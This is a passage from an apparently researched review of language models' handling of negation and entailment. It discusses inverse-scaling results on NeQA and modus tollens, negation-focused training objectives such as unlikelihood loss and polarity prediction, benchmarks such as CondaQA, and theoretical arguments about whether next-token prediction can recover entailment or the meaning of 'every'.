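| Model | Original questions | Negated questions | Negated, solved examples | Negated, examples with reasoning |
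|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada (smallest) | 44 | 54 | 51 | 48 |
| GPT-3 curie | 61 | 36 | 51 | 53 |
| GPT-3 davinci (largest) | 76 | 33 | 22 | 65 |
| text-davinci-001 | 88 | 31 | 9 | 89 |
| text-davinci-002 | 94 | 56 | 79 | 98 |
| text-davinci-003 | 95 | 71 | 80 | 98 |

The formula fits the early models fairly well. If the three GPT-3 models had ignored "not", they would have scored 56%, 39% and 24% on the negated questions. When given solved examples, text-davinci-001 scored 9%, close to the 12% it would have scored by ignoring "not", so the examples evidently taught it the format of the task but not how to handle the negation.

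The fall may be steeper here than on typical questions, because the researchers drew the 100 questions from ones that larger models clearly answered better in their original form. The rise at the bottom of the table may not be an effect of size, because the three text-davinci models differ in how OpenAI trained them, and nobody outside the company knows whether they also differ in size.

The formula also predicts the later models' scores poorly. Zhang and colleagues estimated s by separately testing whether a model could tell negated questions from the originals. Text-davinci-002 did this with 95% accuracy, which gives an s of 0.9 and a predicted score of about 85% on the negated questions, but it scored 56%. The researchers intended the formula to explain the direction of the trends rather than exact scores, but the 29-point gap suggests that detecting "not" is a different skill from using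 it, as Zhou and colleagues later found inside base models.

### Much larger models

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM, a family of Google base models, on the prize tasks. The largest model had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, performance fell as the models grew but rose again at the largest size. It kept falling on four tasks and rose throughout on one.

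The table shows PaLM's accuracy in per cent on the contest's two tasks involving negation, NeQA (300 questions) and modus tollens. In the columns with an example, the prompt included one solved question, with or without its reasoning.

| Parameters | NeQA | NeQA, one example | NeQA, example with reasoning | Modus tollens | Modus tollens, one example | Modus tollens, example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
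| 1 billion | 43.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |
| 8 billion | 46.3 | 54.7 | 52.7 | 0 | 0 | 99.4 |
| 62 billion | 29.0 | 32.7 | 69.3 | 57.7 | 12.5 | 99.8 |
| 540 billion | 40.0 | 61.7 | 89.0 | 76.0 | 78.4 | 100 |

Increasing model size alone had not solved the problem with negation by 2022. On NeQA without examples in the prompt, accuracy fell and then rose as models grew, but the largest model still did worse than the smallest and worse than guessing.

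The 89% matters more for the argument about pretraining. PaLM had been trained only on next-token prediction, and it reached this score after seeing one solved question with its reasoning. With the same example but no reasoning, it scored 61.7%, so most of the improvement came from letting the model write out intermediate steps. Next-token prediction had not prevented PaLM from learning what it needed to answer these questions.

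NeQA is easy in one respect, though. Every question is negated and has only two options, so a model can succeed by answering the question without its negation and choosing the other option. That takes some grasp of negation, but much less than working out which inferences a negated sentence allows.

Modus tollens is the rule that "if p, then q" and "not q" together imply "not p". It is closely related to the reversal of entailment under negation, since in both cases ruling out the larger set rules out the smaller one. One item in the contest states that if John has a pet, then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. The model has to say whether it follows that John doesn't have a pet.

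The contest's organisers suggested that larger models imitate a common human mistake, because people often get modus tollens wrong and models learn from what people write. But the right answer to all 1,236 items was "Yes". The smallest PaLM scored 100% and the next size 0%, which is what we would see if the first always answered "Yes" and the second always answered "No". McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which a reader had also raised in the discussion below *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the announcement of the second-round winners.

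The premise may also have caused trouble. Someone with no dog might well have a cat, so a model with more knowledge of pets may be more likely to reject the conclusion unless it treats the first statement as given. Another reader reported that ChatGPT answered "No" and gave insufficient premises as the reason, then changed its answer when told to use only the given statements.

When given a worked example, even the smallest PaLM model scored 99.6%. Every item has the same form, so a model could copy the example's reasoning and change the names. GPT-4 scored almost perfectly in 2023, so the contest's modus tollens task no longer distinguishes between strong models. But the correct answer is the same for every item, so a high score isn't enough evidence that a model reasons well.

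### More negation with the same objective

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed the training text but kept the objective fixed. They took film-review sentences labelled positive or negative and added a second sentence to each. Most of the added sentences had the form "This does suggest it is good", but a small share had the form "This does not suggest it is bad". They then trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on this text with the ordinary next-token loss and tested whether the models chose the right word after "This does not suggest it is".

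When 0.01% of the examples contained "not", larger models did worse. At 0.1%, performance fell and then rose as models got larger, and at 1% larger models did better. Going through the text three times instead of once had a similar effect. At 0.01%, performance then fell and rose with model size instead of only falling, and at 0.1% it only rose.

According to the researchers, training first reduces the loss on common sentences because they contribute most to the average. Once the model predicts those well, most of the remaining improvement has to come from rare ones. This would also explain why, in Zhou and colleagues' study of OLMo 2's pretraining, accuracy on negated prompts fell early and then partly recovered.

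This is the clearest evidence so far that data can cause inverse scaling on negation, because the objective stayed the same. The 1% share of negated sentences is well below Wikipedia's, but in this artificial text "not" always reversed the next word.

The result seems to conflict with Kassner and Schütze's experiment, in which BERT failed to generalise from a corpus where half the sentences were negated. But they trained BERT from scratch, while GPT-2 was already pretrained on a lot of text and only had to choose between "good" and "bad". The GPT-2 experiment therefore shows that next-token prediction can teach a model to respond to "not" in a fixed sentence, but it doesn't show that the model learns negation in general.

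### Instruction tuning and reasoning

Truong and colleagues took InstructGPT's better scores as evidence against the pretraining objective. The contest's results on NeQA give that argument little support. OpenAI's "FeedME" models, which it fine-tuned with the next-token loss on highly rated samples of model-written text, showed a U-shaped curve. Anthropic's models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a different objective, fell below chance along with their base models. The two companies' models also differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that abandoning next-token prediction helps.

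Instruction tuning did help in a test by García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023), which asked models whether each of about 400,000 sentences was true. According to Bhattarai and Erk's *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2024), base models as large as the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA did worse than guessing on the negated sentences. The instruction-tuned models Flan-T5 and Vicuna did well on them unless the sentence contained a distractor. Both had been trained on text that included negation, so the improvement may again have come from the data.

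Tuned models still do poorly on some tests from 2026, including the benchmark on which Yoon and colleagues found them repeating excluded answers. Hasan and colleagues cite an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026) of how models respond to negation in ethical decisions. Open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation and 100% of the time when it contained a compound one.

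The evidence for step-by-step reasoning is stronger. Reasoning step by step raised PaLM's score on NeQA from 62% to 89%, and text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both reached 98% with it. NeQA was therefore effectively solved in 2023 for models that could reason before answering.

Longer reasoning can introduce mistakes as well as correct them. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that Claude models did worse the longer they reasoned about simple questions worded to resemble famous paradoxes, while OpenAI's o-series models did better. These questions did not involve negation, however.

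CondaQA is a more demanding test than NeQA. It has 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages and covers more than 200 ways of expressing negation, including "a lack of" and "instead of". Crowd workers wrote three new versions of each passage: one that paraphrased the negated sentence, one that changed which part of it was negated, and one that removed the negation. They asked the same question about every version. A model that ignores negation will tend to give the same answer each time, so the strictest score, group consistency, gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly for all the versions.

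*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) seems to report the newest scores on both NeQA and CondaQA, but only for small models. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 63% on 100 NeQA questions. On CondaQA it scored 58.9%, with a group consistency of 14.8%, which is similar to text-davinci-002's 54.0% and 16.3% in 2022. The best NeQA score the paper lists for an earlier model is 71%, but that was for text-davinci-003 without examples or reasoning.

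No one appears to have published CondaQA scores for the leading models of 2026, so we can't tell whether the benchmark still challenges them. Small models' scores are a poor guide because size and reasoning made so much difference on NeQA.

### Penalising the wrong word

The first of the new objectives works by lowering the probability of a word that would make a negated sentence false. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, gave BERT extra training in four steps:

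1. A program takes a sentence from Wikipedia and negates it, turning "Humans have a rational soul" into "Humans do not have a rational soul".
2. It joins the two sentences, with the original as a reference that the model should treat as true.
3. It hides a word in the negated sentence, here "soul".
4. Training penalises the model according to the probability it gives the hidden word.

The penalty is the unlikelihood loss:

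unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of the unwanted word. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty rises from about 0.2 bits when p is 1/8 to 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 3 bits when p is 7/8. The ordinary loss, −log p, would fall from 3 bits to 1 bit and then to about 0.2 bits over the same values of p.

A model could satisfy this loss by avoiding any word that had just appeared. To prevent that, the researchers had half the paired examples repeat the original sentence without negating it, and they added a second loss that penalized BERT for changing its predictions on those examples. They also applied the second loss to ordinary Wikipedia sentences so that BERT would retain what it had already learned.

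They tested the method on Kassner and Schütze's negated facts, counting an error whenever the model's top prediction was the correct answer to the original statement. Averaged over the four groups of facts, the error rate fell from 9.0% to 3.9%. The starting rate was low only because BERT completed just 17% of the original statements correctly, a figure that didn't change after the extra training.

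Some of the new answers were sensible. BERT had completed both "iOS is developed by" and "iOS is not developed by" with "Apple", and it now completed the second with "Microsoft". But any word except the original answer counts as correct on the test. After "Charles Nodier did not die in", BERT's top prediction changed from "Paris" to "vain". "Die in vain" is a natural phrase, but the change is not evidence that the model reasoned about where Nodier died.

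Hosseini and colleagues also trained a version with only the second loss, which reduced the error rate to 8.0%. This control shows that extra training alone had little effect, but it doesn't separate the effect of the new objective from that of the new text, because the second loss applied to the sentences that the program hadn't negated.

It is hard to compare the new loss fairly with the usual one, because the program's negated sentences are false. Training BERT with the usual loss to complete "Humans do not have a rational" would teach it to answer "soul". The new method adds both a new loss and information about which sentences are false. Ordinary text could include the same information, such as "Humans have a rational soul, so it is wrong to say that they do not." If training on such text with the usual loss worked equally well, the usual objective would not be the cause of the poor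 handling of negation.

Yoon and colleagues came closer to such a comparison when they tested their confidence-based objective against ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data. Ordinary fine-tuning changed about as many answers as their objective did, but with much less variety.

The unlikelihood method was also fragile. Without the reference sentence, the error rate was 8.1%, about the same as in the control. On the larger version of BERT, the original settings slightly increased the errors. A much higher learning rate reduced them, but the model then got fewer of the original facts right.

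### Labelling false sentences

Bhattarai and Erk used ELECTRA, which learns to spot altered words instead of predicting missing ones. In its normal training, a small network replaces some words in a text with plausible alternatives. A second network, the discriminator, labels every word "original" or "replaced". The discriminator learns from every word, and its training signal doesn't depend directly on which continuation is most likely.

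Bhattarai and Erk changed the labels so that "replaced" marks words that make a sentence false. In "Berlin is the capital of Germany", every word counts as original. In "Berlin is not the capital of Germany", the discriminator should label at least one word, such as "Berlin", as replaced, even though nobody has replaced it.

The researchers prepared 140,000 examples from Kassner and Schütze's negated facts and the original versions. They mixed these with about 320,000 passages from books and Wikipedia, including more negated Wikipedia passages than usual. They then continued training the smallest version of ELECTRA (about 14 million parameters) on this mixture.

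The study changes the text and the labels together and has no version trained on the same text with ELECTRA's usual labels, so any improvement could come from the extra negated passages. Every factual sentence with "not" that the study adds is false, so a model could learn to associate "not" with falsehood without learning to judge a true sentence like "Berlin is not the capital of France".

### Predicting whether a negation comes next

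In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) further trained BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks that need no human labels. In one, polarity prediction, the model reads a sentence and predicts whether the next one contains a negation. For example, if "The computer screen stayed blank" is followed by "It didn't display any images", the correct answer is yes.

In the second task, the model takes both sentences and predicts whether the second really followed the first. Half the time, a program has reversed the second sentence's meaning by adding or removing a negation, as in "It displayed some images". The model should reject these reversed versions.

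The table gives accuracy on CondaQA in per cent, with group consistency in brackets. All the models also trained on CondaQA's own examples.

| Model | No extra training | Polarity prediction | Reversed next sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.4 (3.4) | 47.2 (2.7) | 47.8 (3.6) |
| BERT-large | 48.5 (3.6) | 51.8 (8.4) | 51.9 (11.1) |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2 (2.4) | 56.1 (16.9) | 57.3 (17.6) |
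| RoBERTa-large | 64.9 (29.6) | 67.3 (33.5) | 68.0 (34.0) |

Rezaei and Blanco report improvements of 1.8 to 9.1 percentage points on CondaQA. The largest came from the reversed-sentence task, while polarity prediction added at most 7.9 points. CondaQA's format differs greatly from that of either task, so the gains transfer better than those of a method that only learns to avoid one word.

The reason for the gains is less clear. The second task rewards a model for understanding negation, because the model has to detect that a blank screen is incompatible with a display of images. Polarity prediction rewards this much less directly, since the model has to predict whether the next sentence is negated but is not given that sentence. It could do reasonably well by learning that negated sentences often follow sentences about failures or surprises.

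Polarity prediction improved RoBERTa-base most on the passages from which crowd workers had removed the negation, raising its accuracy from 44.1% to 59.0%. On the original passages, accuracy rose only from 50.1% to 56.2%. The model may have been giving the same answer to every version of a passage and begun to distinguish them after the extra training. Alternatively, the training may only have made it better at answering questions about passages.

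A version trained with ordinary word prediction on the same sentences would help to choose between these explanations. Rezaei and Blanco left it out as redundant, because BERT and RoBERTa had already trained on Wikipedia that way. But half the target sentences in their data contained a negation, several times the normal rate, so the models had not trained on this mixture of text before.

### "Unhappy" and "no longer"

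Most of this work focuses on "not", "n't" and "never", but English also has affixal negation, which uses a prefix or suffix, as in "unhappy" and "careless". To test whether the type of negation matters, Tan and Blanco collected 1.8 million examples for polarity prediction, with the negative examples split equally among affixal negations, single words like "not" and phrases like "no longer". They trained four main models on each type separately and on all three together.

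On CondaQA, the affixal examples produced the best accuracy for all four models. RoBERTa-large improved most, from 54.1% to 68.0%, which Tan and Blanco report as a relative gain of 25.8%. But 68.0% is only about 3 points above the 64.9% that Rezaei and Blanco had got from the same model without extra training. The two Llama models improved by 1.5 points (1 billion parameters) and 0.7 points (3 billion), and the second gain was not statistically significant.

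To check whether the gains came from extra training in general, Tan and Blanco ran a control in which they trained the same models on sentences without negation, using BERT's original task of judging whether one sentence follows another. Three of the four models got worse on CondaQA. But RoBERTa-large rose from 54.1% to 63.9%, so about 70% of its improvement came without any negation in the training examples. The control changes both the task and the text, so it doesn't show which change helped the other models.

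A second experiment isolates the effect of data better because the objective stayed the same. The researchers took the six most common negations of each type and used the same number of examples for each. The table shows percentage accuracy on CondaQA.

| Model | No extra training | Affixal | Single words | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 46.8 | 47.9 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.1 | 66.4 | 66.1 | 65.8 |
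| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.6 | 52.3 | 49.3 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.9 | 59.6 | 55.6 | 59.5 |

The affixal examples gave the best results every time, though often by a very small margin. The examples with single words like "not" made BERT-large and the larger Llama perform worse than before. A new objective can therefore help or harm a model, depending on the choice of examples.

Tan and Blanco suggest that affixal negations help more because they are more varied and less familiar to the models. But in polarity prediction, the model reads only the sentence before the one with "unable" or "uncomfortable", so the examples may differ mainly in the situations they describe.

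### Do the gains carry over to inference?

Three of these studies also tested their models on Hossain and colleagues' negated NLI pairs, after training them on the ordinary NLI datasets. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the new training. The first row shows the score for always giving the most common answer.

| Model and extra training | Negated RTE | Negated SNLI | Negated MNLI |
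|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 78.9 | 56.5 | 39.3 |
| BERT-base, unlikelihood (Hosseini and colleagues) | 65.5 → 74.5 | 44.2 → 46.0 | 60.6 → 60.9 |
| ELECTRA-Small, falsity labels (Bhattarai and Erk) | 50.4 → 70.3 | 46.9 → 42.3 | 61.0 → 61.6 |
| BERT-large, reversed next sentence (Rezaei and Blanco) | 53.4 → 78.9 | 50.0 → 52.7 | 67.5 → 67.7 |
| RoBERTa-large, reversed next sentence (Rezaei and Blanco) | 84.7 → 87.2 | 56.0 → 56.5 | 69.9 → 69.9 |

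The big improvements are all on RTE, where a model could gain a lot by simply answering "not entailment" more often when it saw "not". After training, BERT-large gets exactly the score it would get by always answering "not entailment". The ELECTRA model had also just trained on factual sentences in which "not" always meant falsehood, which could easily have taught it to favor that answer. None of the studies gives separate scores for the two answers, so we can't check whether this explains the gains.

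On MNLI, where the answers are more evenly divided, none of the models in the table gained as much as one point. With Rezaei and Blanco's reversed sentences, BERT-base improved slightly more, from 63.5% to 65.0%. Hosseini and colleagues suspected that training on a dataset as large as MNLI had erased what BERT had just learned about negation. Bhattarai and Erk offer a different reason. When they removed every pair with the answer "neutral", ELECTRA scored 88.9% on the negated pairs without the new training and 88.4% with it. The model could already tell entailment from contradiction in negated sentences. It had difficulty recognising when a negated sentence left the matter open, and the new labels did not teach it to do so.

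Tan and Blanco tested the reversal of inference more directly. On the negated part of MoNLI, where guessing would score 50%, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large began at 6% and reached 19.5% and 21.5% at best, so they still usually drew the inference in the wrong direction. The larger Llama rose from 53.4% to 64.4% on ScoNe, but a model that ignored negation entirely could score about 67%, because in four of ScoNe's six kinds of sentence the right answer is the same as it would be without negation.

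Training on labelled examples of the inference itself worked far better. When Tan and Blanco trained BERT and RoBERTa directly on the two benchmarks' training sets, accuracy passed 99% on several of the test sets.

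## Could a perfect next-word predictor recover what sentences entail?

Every model in these experiments predicts text imperfectly, so its mistakes might come from too little data or too few parameters. To judge next-token prediction itself, we can imagine a perfect predictor, whose probabilities exactly match how often each continuation follows each stretch of text. No model could have a lower average loss, so if even this predictor's probabilities contained no information about which sentences entail which, larger models and longer training would not help.

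### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form (the words as they appear in text) has no way to learn what the words mean. As Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) summarise the argument in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, understanding requires grasping what a speaker intends to communicate, or at least the conventional link between words and what they stand for, and neither appears explicitly in the text a model learns from.

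Suppose someone swapped each word about dogs with the matching word about cats in everything ever written, so that "bark" became "miaow" and "miaow" became "bark". A model trained on the altered text could reach the same loss as one trained on the original, and nothing in the text would show that "dog" now referred to cats.

But the exchange doesn't change the pattern of entailment. "Ann owns a dog" still entails "Ann owns an animal", and "not" still reverses the inference. A model could therefore learn which sentences entail which without learning which animal "dog" refers to. Words like "not" and "every" don't refer to things in the world, and most of their meaning is their effect on entailment. Text might therefore teach a model what "not" means even if Bender and Koller are right that it can't teach what "dog" refers to.

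### A speaker who picks true sentences at random

People choose words partly for their meaning, so meaning affects which sentences appear together. The linguist Zellig Harris suggested in 1954 that such patterns could serve as data for a theory of meaning. In 2022, Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen developed this idea into a proof that entailment can be inferred from a perfect predictor's probabilities.

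The simplest version of the proof concerns a speaker who knows the situation and picks each sentence at random from those that are true in it. Let p(xy) be the probability that this speaker says x and then y. A next-token model can calculate the same quantity by multiplying its probabilities for the tokens of both sentences. Then:

x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx)

To see why, let P(w) be the probability of situation w, and n(w) the number of sentences true in it. In that situation, the speaker says x and then y with probability 1/n(w)² if both are true, and never does so otherwise. The difference between the two probabilities is therefore:

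p(xx) − p(xy) = Σ P(w)/n(w)², summing over the situations where x is true and y is false

Every term in the sum is positive, so the difference is zero only if there are no such situations, which is what entailment means.

For example, suppose a speaker has one, two or three cats, with equal probability, and can say "I have at least one cat", "at least two" or "at least three". With three cats, all three sentences are true, so the speaker says "at least three" and then "at least two" with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Both sentences are true only when the speaker has three cats, which happens a third of the time, so p(three, two) is 1/3 × 1/9 = 1/27, or 4/108. The table gives all nine probabilities in 108ths.

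| First sentence | then "at least one" | then "at least two" | then "at least three" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least one" | 49 | 13 | 4 |
| "At least two" | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| "At least three" | 4 | 4 | 4 |

One sentence entails another if the speaker is as likely to follow the first with the second as to say the first twice. In the bottom row, all three numbers are 4, so "at least three" entails the other two sentences. In the middle row, the speaker says "at least two" twice with probability 13/108 but follows it with "at least three" with probability only 4/108, so "at least two" does not entail "at least three".

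The same test works under negation. Suppose the four situations from earlier, in which Ann owns a dog, a cat, both or neither, are equally likely. The speaker can say that Ann owns a dog, that she owns an animal, or the negation of either, and exactly two of these four sentences are true in each situation. The probability of saying "Ann does not own an animal" and then "Ann does not own a dog" is 1/16, the same as the probability of saying "Ann does not own an animal" twice, so the first sentence entails the second. The reverse inference fails because the probability of saying "Ann does not own a dog" and then "Ann does not own an animal" is 1/16, while the probability of saying "Ann does not own a dog" twice is 1/8. A perfect predictor of this speaker would have to match these probabilities, which fit the pattern of downward entailment, where the inference under negation runs from "animal"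 to "dog".

However, the test relies on exact equality, which makes it fragile in practice. If y is false in only one in a million of the situations where x is true, p(xy) and p(xx) will be almost identical, and a small error in a model's probabilities could hide the difference.

### Speakers who avoid the obvious

Real people don't talk like this random speaker, who doesn't avoid repeating sentences. The 2022 proof therefore also covers a speaker who tries to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice said cooperative speakers do. After "I have two cats", such a speaker won't say "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing, but might say "One is orange", which adds information.

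In this model, the probability of saying y after x in situation w is proportional to exp(i − c). Here i is the information that y adds for the listener, and c is the cost of saying it, which is higher for longer sentences. The test for entailment uses an end-of-text symbol, written $:

score(x, y) = log [p(xy) / p(x$)] − log [p(yy) / p(y$)]

The first ratio compares saying y after x with stopping after x. If x entails y, neither saying y nor stopping adds information, so the ratio depends only on their costs. The same is true of the second ratio, which compares repeating y after y with stopping after y. The two ratios are therefore equal, and the score is zero.

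Suppose the speaker is 1,000 times as likely to stop after "I have two cats" as to add "I have a cat", and 1,000 times as likely to stop after "I have a cat" as to repeat it. The score is log(1/1,000) − log(1/1,000), which is zero. If the speaker is twice as likely to add "One is orange" after "I have two cats" as to stop, but 1,000 times as likely to stop after "One is orange" as to repeat it, the score is log(2) − log(1/1,000), or about 11 bits.

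A score of zero doesn't quite guarantee entailment. Merrill and colleagues explain that, according to an erratum to the 2022 work, the score can also be zero when y nearly contradicts x. In that case, y is false in most situations where x is true but very informative in the few where y is true, and the two effects can cancel out.

Real speakers are more complicated than the speakers Grice described, but another result in the 2022 work requires only that different patterns of entailment would lead people to produce at least some texts with different probabilities. Some relation among the probabilities then determines which sentences entail which. Unlike the formula above, this result doesn't identify the relation or guarantee that a computer could calculate it.

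These proofs are a good answer to the claim that text contains no information about entailment, but they do not show that a model will use that information. Someone who knows the right formula could compute entailments from a perfect predictor's probabilities. But if the predictor were prompted with the question of whether one sentence follows from another, it would still output whichever answer people most often write.

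### How much text would it take?

The 2022 work also estimates how many sentences a researcher would have to count to apply the test without a language model. The estimate is about 10¹⁰ for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. Each extra word multiplies the requirement by 21, because the calculation assumes that English offers about 20 plausible choices for each word.

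By this estimate, the roughly 750 billion sentences that Llama 3.1 405B learned from are enough to guarantee accurate scores for five-word sentences but not six-word ones. Ten-word sentences would need more than 100,000 times as much text. Counting might sometimes succeed with less text, but without that guarantee.

A language model can do better than counting because it can estimate the probability of sentences that don't appear in its training data. One small experiment used an artificial language of seven sentences about three possible situations, with up to 10 million texts generated by a simulated informative speaker. A simple model that predicts each sentence from the previous two separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than raw counts did.

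The test is also hard to apply to English because it needs an accurate value for p(yy), the probability that someone says a sentence twice in a row, and people rarely do that. Training reduces the average loss over real text, so it does little to make a model's estimate of such a rare event accurate. If a model gives a repeated sentence a probability of one in a billion when the true value is one in a million, the error barely affects its average loss but shifts the entailment score by about 10 bits. A model with a nearly perfect loss could easily make this error, although a perfect predictor would not.

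### Real models, with the test reversed

In 2024, Merrill and colleagues applied the formula to 12 models, most of them base models, from a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to Llama 2 with 70 billion. They used four large collections of labelled sentence pairs, including RTE and MNLI, and reduced the labels to "entailment" and "not entailment".

The scores distinguished the two groups better than chance on all four collections, and better than a control based on sentence length, but in the wrong direction. The theory predicts lower scores for entailed pairs than for pairs where the premise leaves the hypothesis open. Entailed pairs scored higher instead, because the models gave entailed sentences a higher probability than the theory allows. The pattern was similar when the researchers left out contradictions.

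Models that predicted web text more accurately generally did better on the reversed test. Pythia 12B, a base model whose developers published copies from different stages of training, also improved as training went on. Its scores on three of the collections rose sharply after about 1 billion tokens. These results suggest that models learn something related to entailment as they get better at predicting text.

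Repeated words may explain some or all of this result. In these collections, an entailed hypothesis often repeats words from the premise, and language models tend to give higher probabilities to words that have just appeared. The control for sentence length doesn't rule out this explanation. A control matched for shared words would show how much of the result depends on entailment.

Merrill and colleagues also built five smaller sets of sentences, each testing one kind of inference. The reversed test worked better for quantifiers, but the non-entailed hypotheses in that set contradicted their premises. For a premise like "All of the crops failed", the entailed hypothesis was "Some of the crops failed" and the other was "None of the crops failed". The original theory also predicts a lower score for a contradiction than for an entailed sentence, so the result shows only that the models assigned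 contradictions a low probability. It doesn't show that they could tell an entailment from a claim that might or might not be true.

The original test worked better for "and" and "or". "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia" but not "I saw James and Olivia". Hardly anyone would follow "I saw James" with "I saw James or Olivia", so the theory's assumption that speakers are informative holds here. None of the five sets included inferences from general to specific terms, such as from not owning an animal to not owning a dog.

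### Why people write what the reader already knows

To find out why the direction was reversed, Merrill and colleagues searched real text for sentences that the previous five sentences entail. They counted a sentence only if two separate classifiers identified it and it then passed a manual check, so the true rates are probably higher than those in the table.

| Source | Sentences entailed by the previous five |
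|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.24% |
| Books | 0.27% |
| Reuters news | 0.38% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.50% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 0.82% |
| Multi-News (news articles) | 1.88% |

These percentages are roughly 50 to 400 times the maximum that the theory of informative speakers predicts. The researchers estimate that under this theory, a speaker who could say something informative at the same length would choose an entailed sentence with a probability of at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%.

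About 44% of the entailed sentences repeated an earlier statement, often for emphasis. One Yelp reviewer complained about a lemon in a beer and then added that it was a lemon, not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as a statement of disappointment at the end of a detailed complaint about oysters.

Repetition makes sense if a listener might miss something the first time. A version of the test revised for speakers who allow for this still worked better in reverse. It was more accurate than the original test, but adding blank spaces to the text, which gave the models extra computation without extra meaning, had a similar effect.

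Summaries and conclusions offer a more promising explanation. If x explains y, a listener can process y more easily after hearing x, so y costs less to say. Merrill and colleagues write Δ(x, y) for this saving, which changes the score to:

score(x, y) = original score + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y)

A premise that entails a conclusion often helps to explain it. If it helps enough, entailed sentences will have higher scores than others. This could also account for the exception with "or", because "I saw James" doesn't prepare a listener for a mention of Olivia.

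Merrill and colleagues tested the idea by adding irrelevant sentences to the premise, such as "James lives in Tokyo" between "Olivia lives in Paris" and "Olivia lives in France". If the explanation is right, these distractions should lower the score. They did for all the models with about 70 billion parameters, but results for smaller models were inconsistent. The researchers call this weak evidence and acknowledge that the models' errors in estimating probabilities could have caused the reversal.

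The reversal means that nobody yet has a formula for reliably inferring entailment from a real model's probabilities, because the direction of the best test depends on the kind of sentence. It doesn't undermine the general claim that text carries information about entailment.

### The argument that language models cannot learn "every"

In *Limits for learning with Language Models*, Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) claim to prove that language models cannot learn the meaning of "every", and they extend the conclusion to words like "some", "most", "always", "never" and "if". If they are right, language models may also be unable to learn entailment, because one sentence entails another only if the second is true in every situation where the first is.

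They represent a situation as a list, such as "object 1 is blue, object 2 is blue, object 3 is not blue", and ask whether a model can learn which lists make "Every object is blue" true. The main argument has four steps:

1. Understanding "every" requires judging lists of any length, including infinite ones.
2. A model has learned the word if, after training, some fixed threshold separates the lists. Given the hypothesis that every object is blue, the lists that fit it must have probabilities above the threshold, and no other list may rise above it.
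3. A language model finds the probability of a list by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, so longer lists have lower probabilities.
4. An all-blue list will therefore fall below any threshold if it is long enough, so the model has not learned "every".

A separate proof replaces the third step with the assumption that the model gives all possible hypotheses equal weight before training.

Asher and colleagues then extend their argument to any concept that can't be settled by checking a fixed, finite part of an infinite list. One red object shows that "Every object is blue" is false, but no finite number of blue objects can show that it is true. Conversely, one blue object shows that "Some object is blue" is true, but no finite number of red objects can show that it is false. If they are right, a model could learn "The first ten objects are blue" but neither of the other two sentences.

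They also conclude that each model has a list length beyond which it cannot learn "every", even for finite lists. This matters more in practice than the claim about infinity, because nearly every list a model has to judge is finite.

### Low probability is not a judgement of falsehood

The argument's main weakness is that it treats the probability of a list as the model's estimate of whether the sentence is true. Any particular list of 1,000 coin tosses has a tiny probability, but anyone can still check whether every toss came up heads.

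A hypothetical model is given the sentence "Every object is blue", followed by a list of objects, and assigns "blue" a probability of 0.99 for each one. The table compares the probability of an all-blue list with that of a list in which one particular object is red.

| Objects | All blue | One red | A threshold between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.0091 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.0037 | 0.1 |
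| 1,000 | 0.000043 | 0.00000044 | 0.00001 |

Both probabilities fall as the list grows, but the all-blue list is always 99 times as likely as the other. A threshold can therefore separate them at any given length, though no single threshold works for all lengths. Asher and colleagues' definition allows the threshold to vary with length, because it sets one for each hypothesis and they treat lists of different lengths as different hypotheses. Under this definition, the model learns "every" for lists of any finite length, which contradicts their claim of a finite limit.

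The mistake seems to lie in the step from infinite lists to finite ones, which covers only a model that wrongly accepts a list containing a non-blue object. The model in the main proof makes the opposite error, giving too low a probability to a list that is all blue.

The probability of a long list doesn't have to approach zero either. Suppose the model's probability for a non-blue object shrinks as the list continues, from 1/4 at the first position to 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. The probability of an all-blue list then falls with every object but never drops below 1/2. Asher and colleagues infer that, because the probability keeps falling, it must eventually fall below any threshold. This example shows that the inference is invalid.

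A next-token model can answer a question about a list without relying on the list's probability. Given the list and the question "Is every object blue?", it has to predict "yes" or "no". It can give "yes" a probability of 0.99 whether the list has ten objects or 1,000.

### A starting point from which nobody could learn

The proof that assumes equal weights has a different problem, because a learner with those weights can't use the objects it has seen to predict the next one. Suppose that three objects can each be blue or red, and that the learner considers all eight possible patterns equally likely. After it sees two blue objects, two patterns remain, one with a blue third object and one with a red one, so it still gives blue a probability of 1/2. With a larger set, it would do the same after a million blue objects, because every pattern for the rest would remain equally likely.

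No learner, human or machine, could generalise from this starting point. Asher and colleagues deny that they are merely restating the philosophical problem of how past observations can justify predictions. They say their argument uses particular features of language models and establishes a finite limit. But this proof relies on the equal weights, which are not a known feature of language models.

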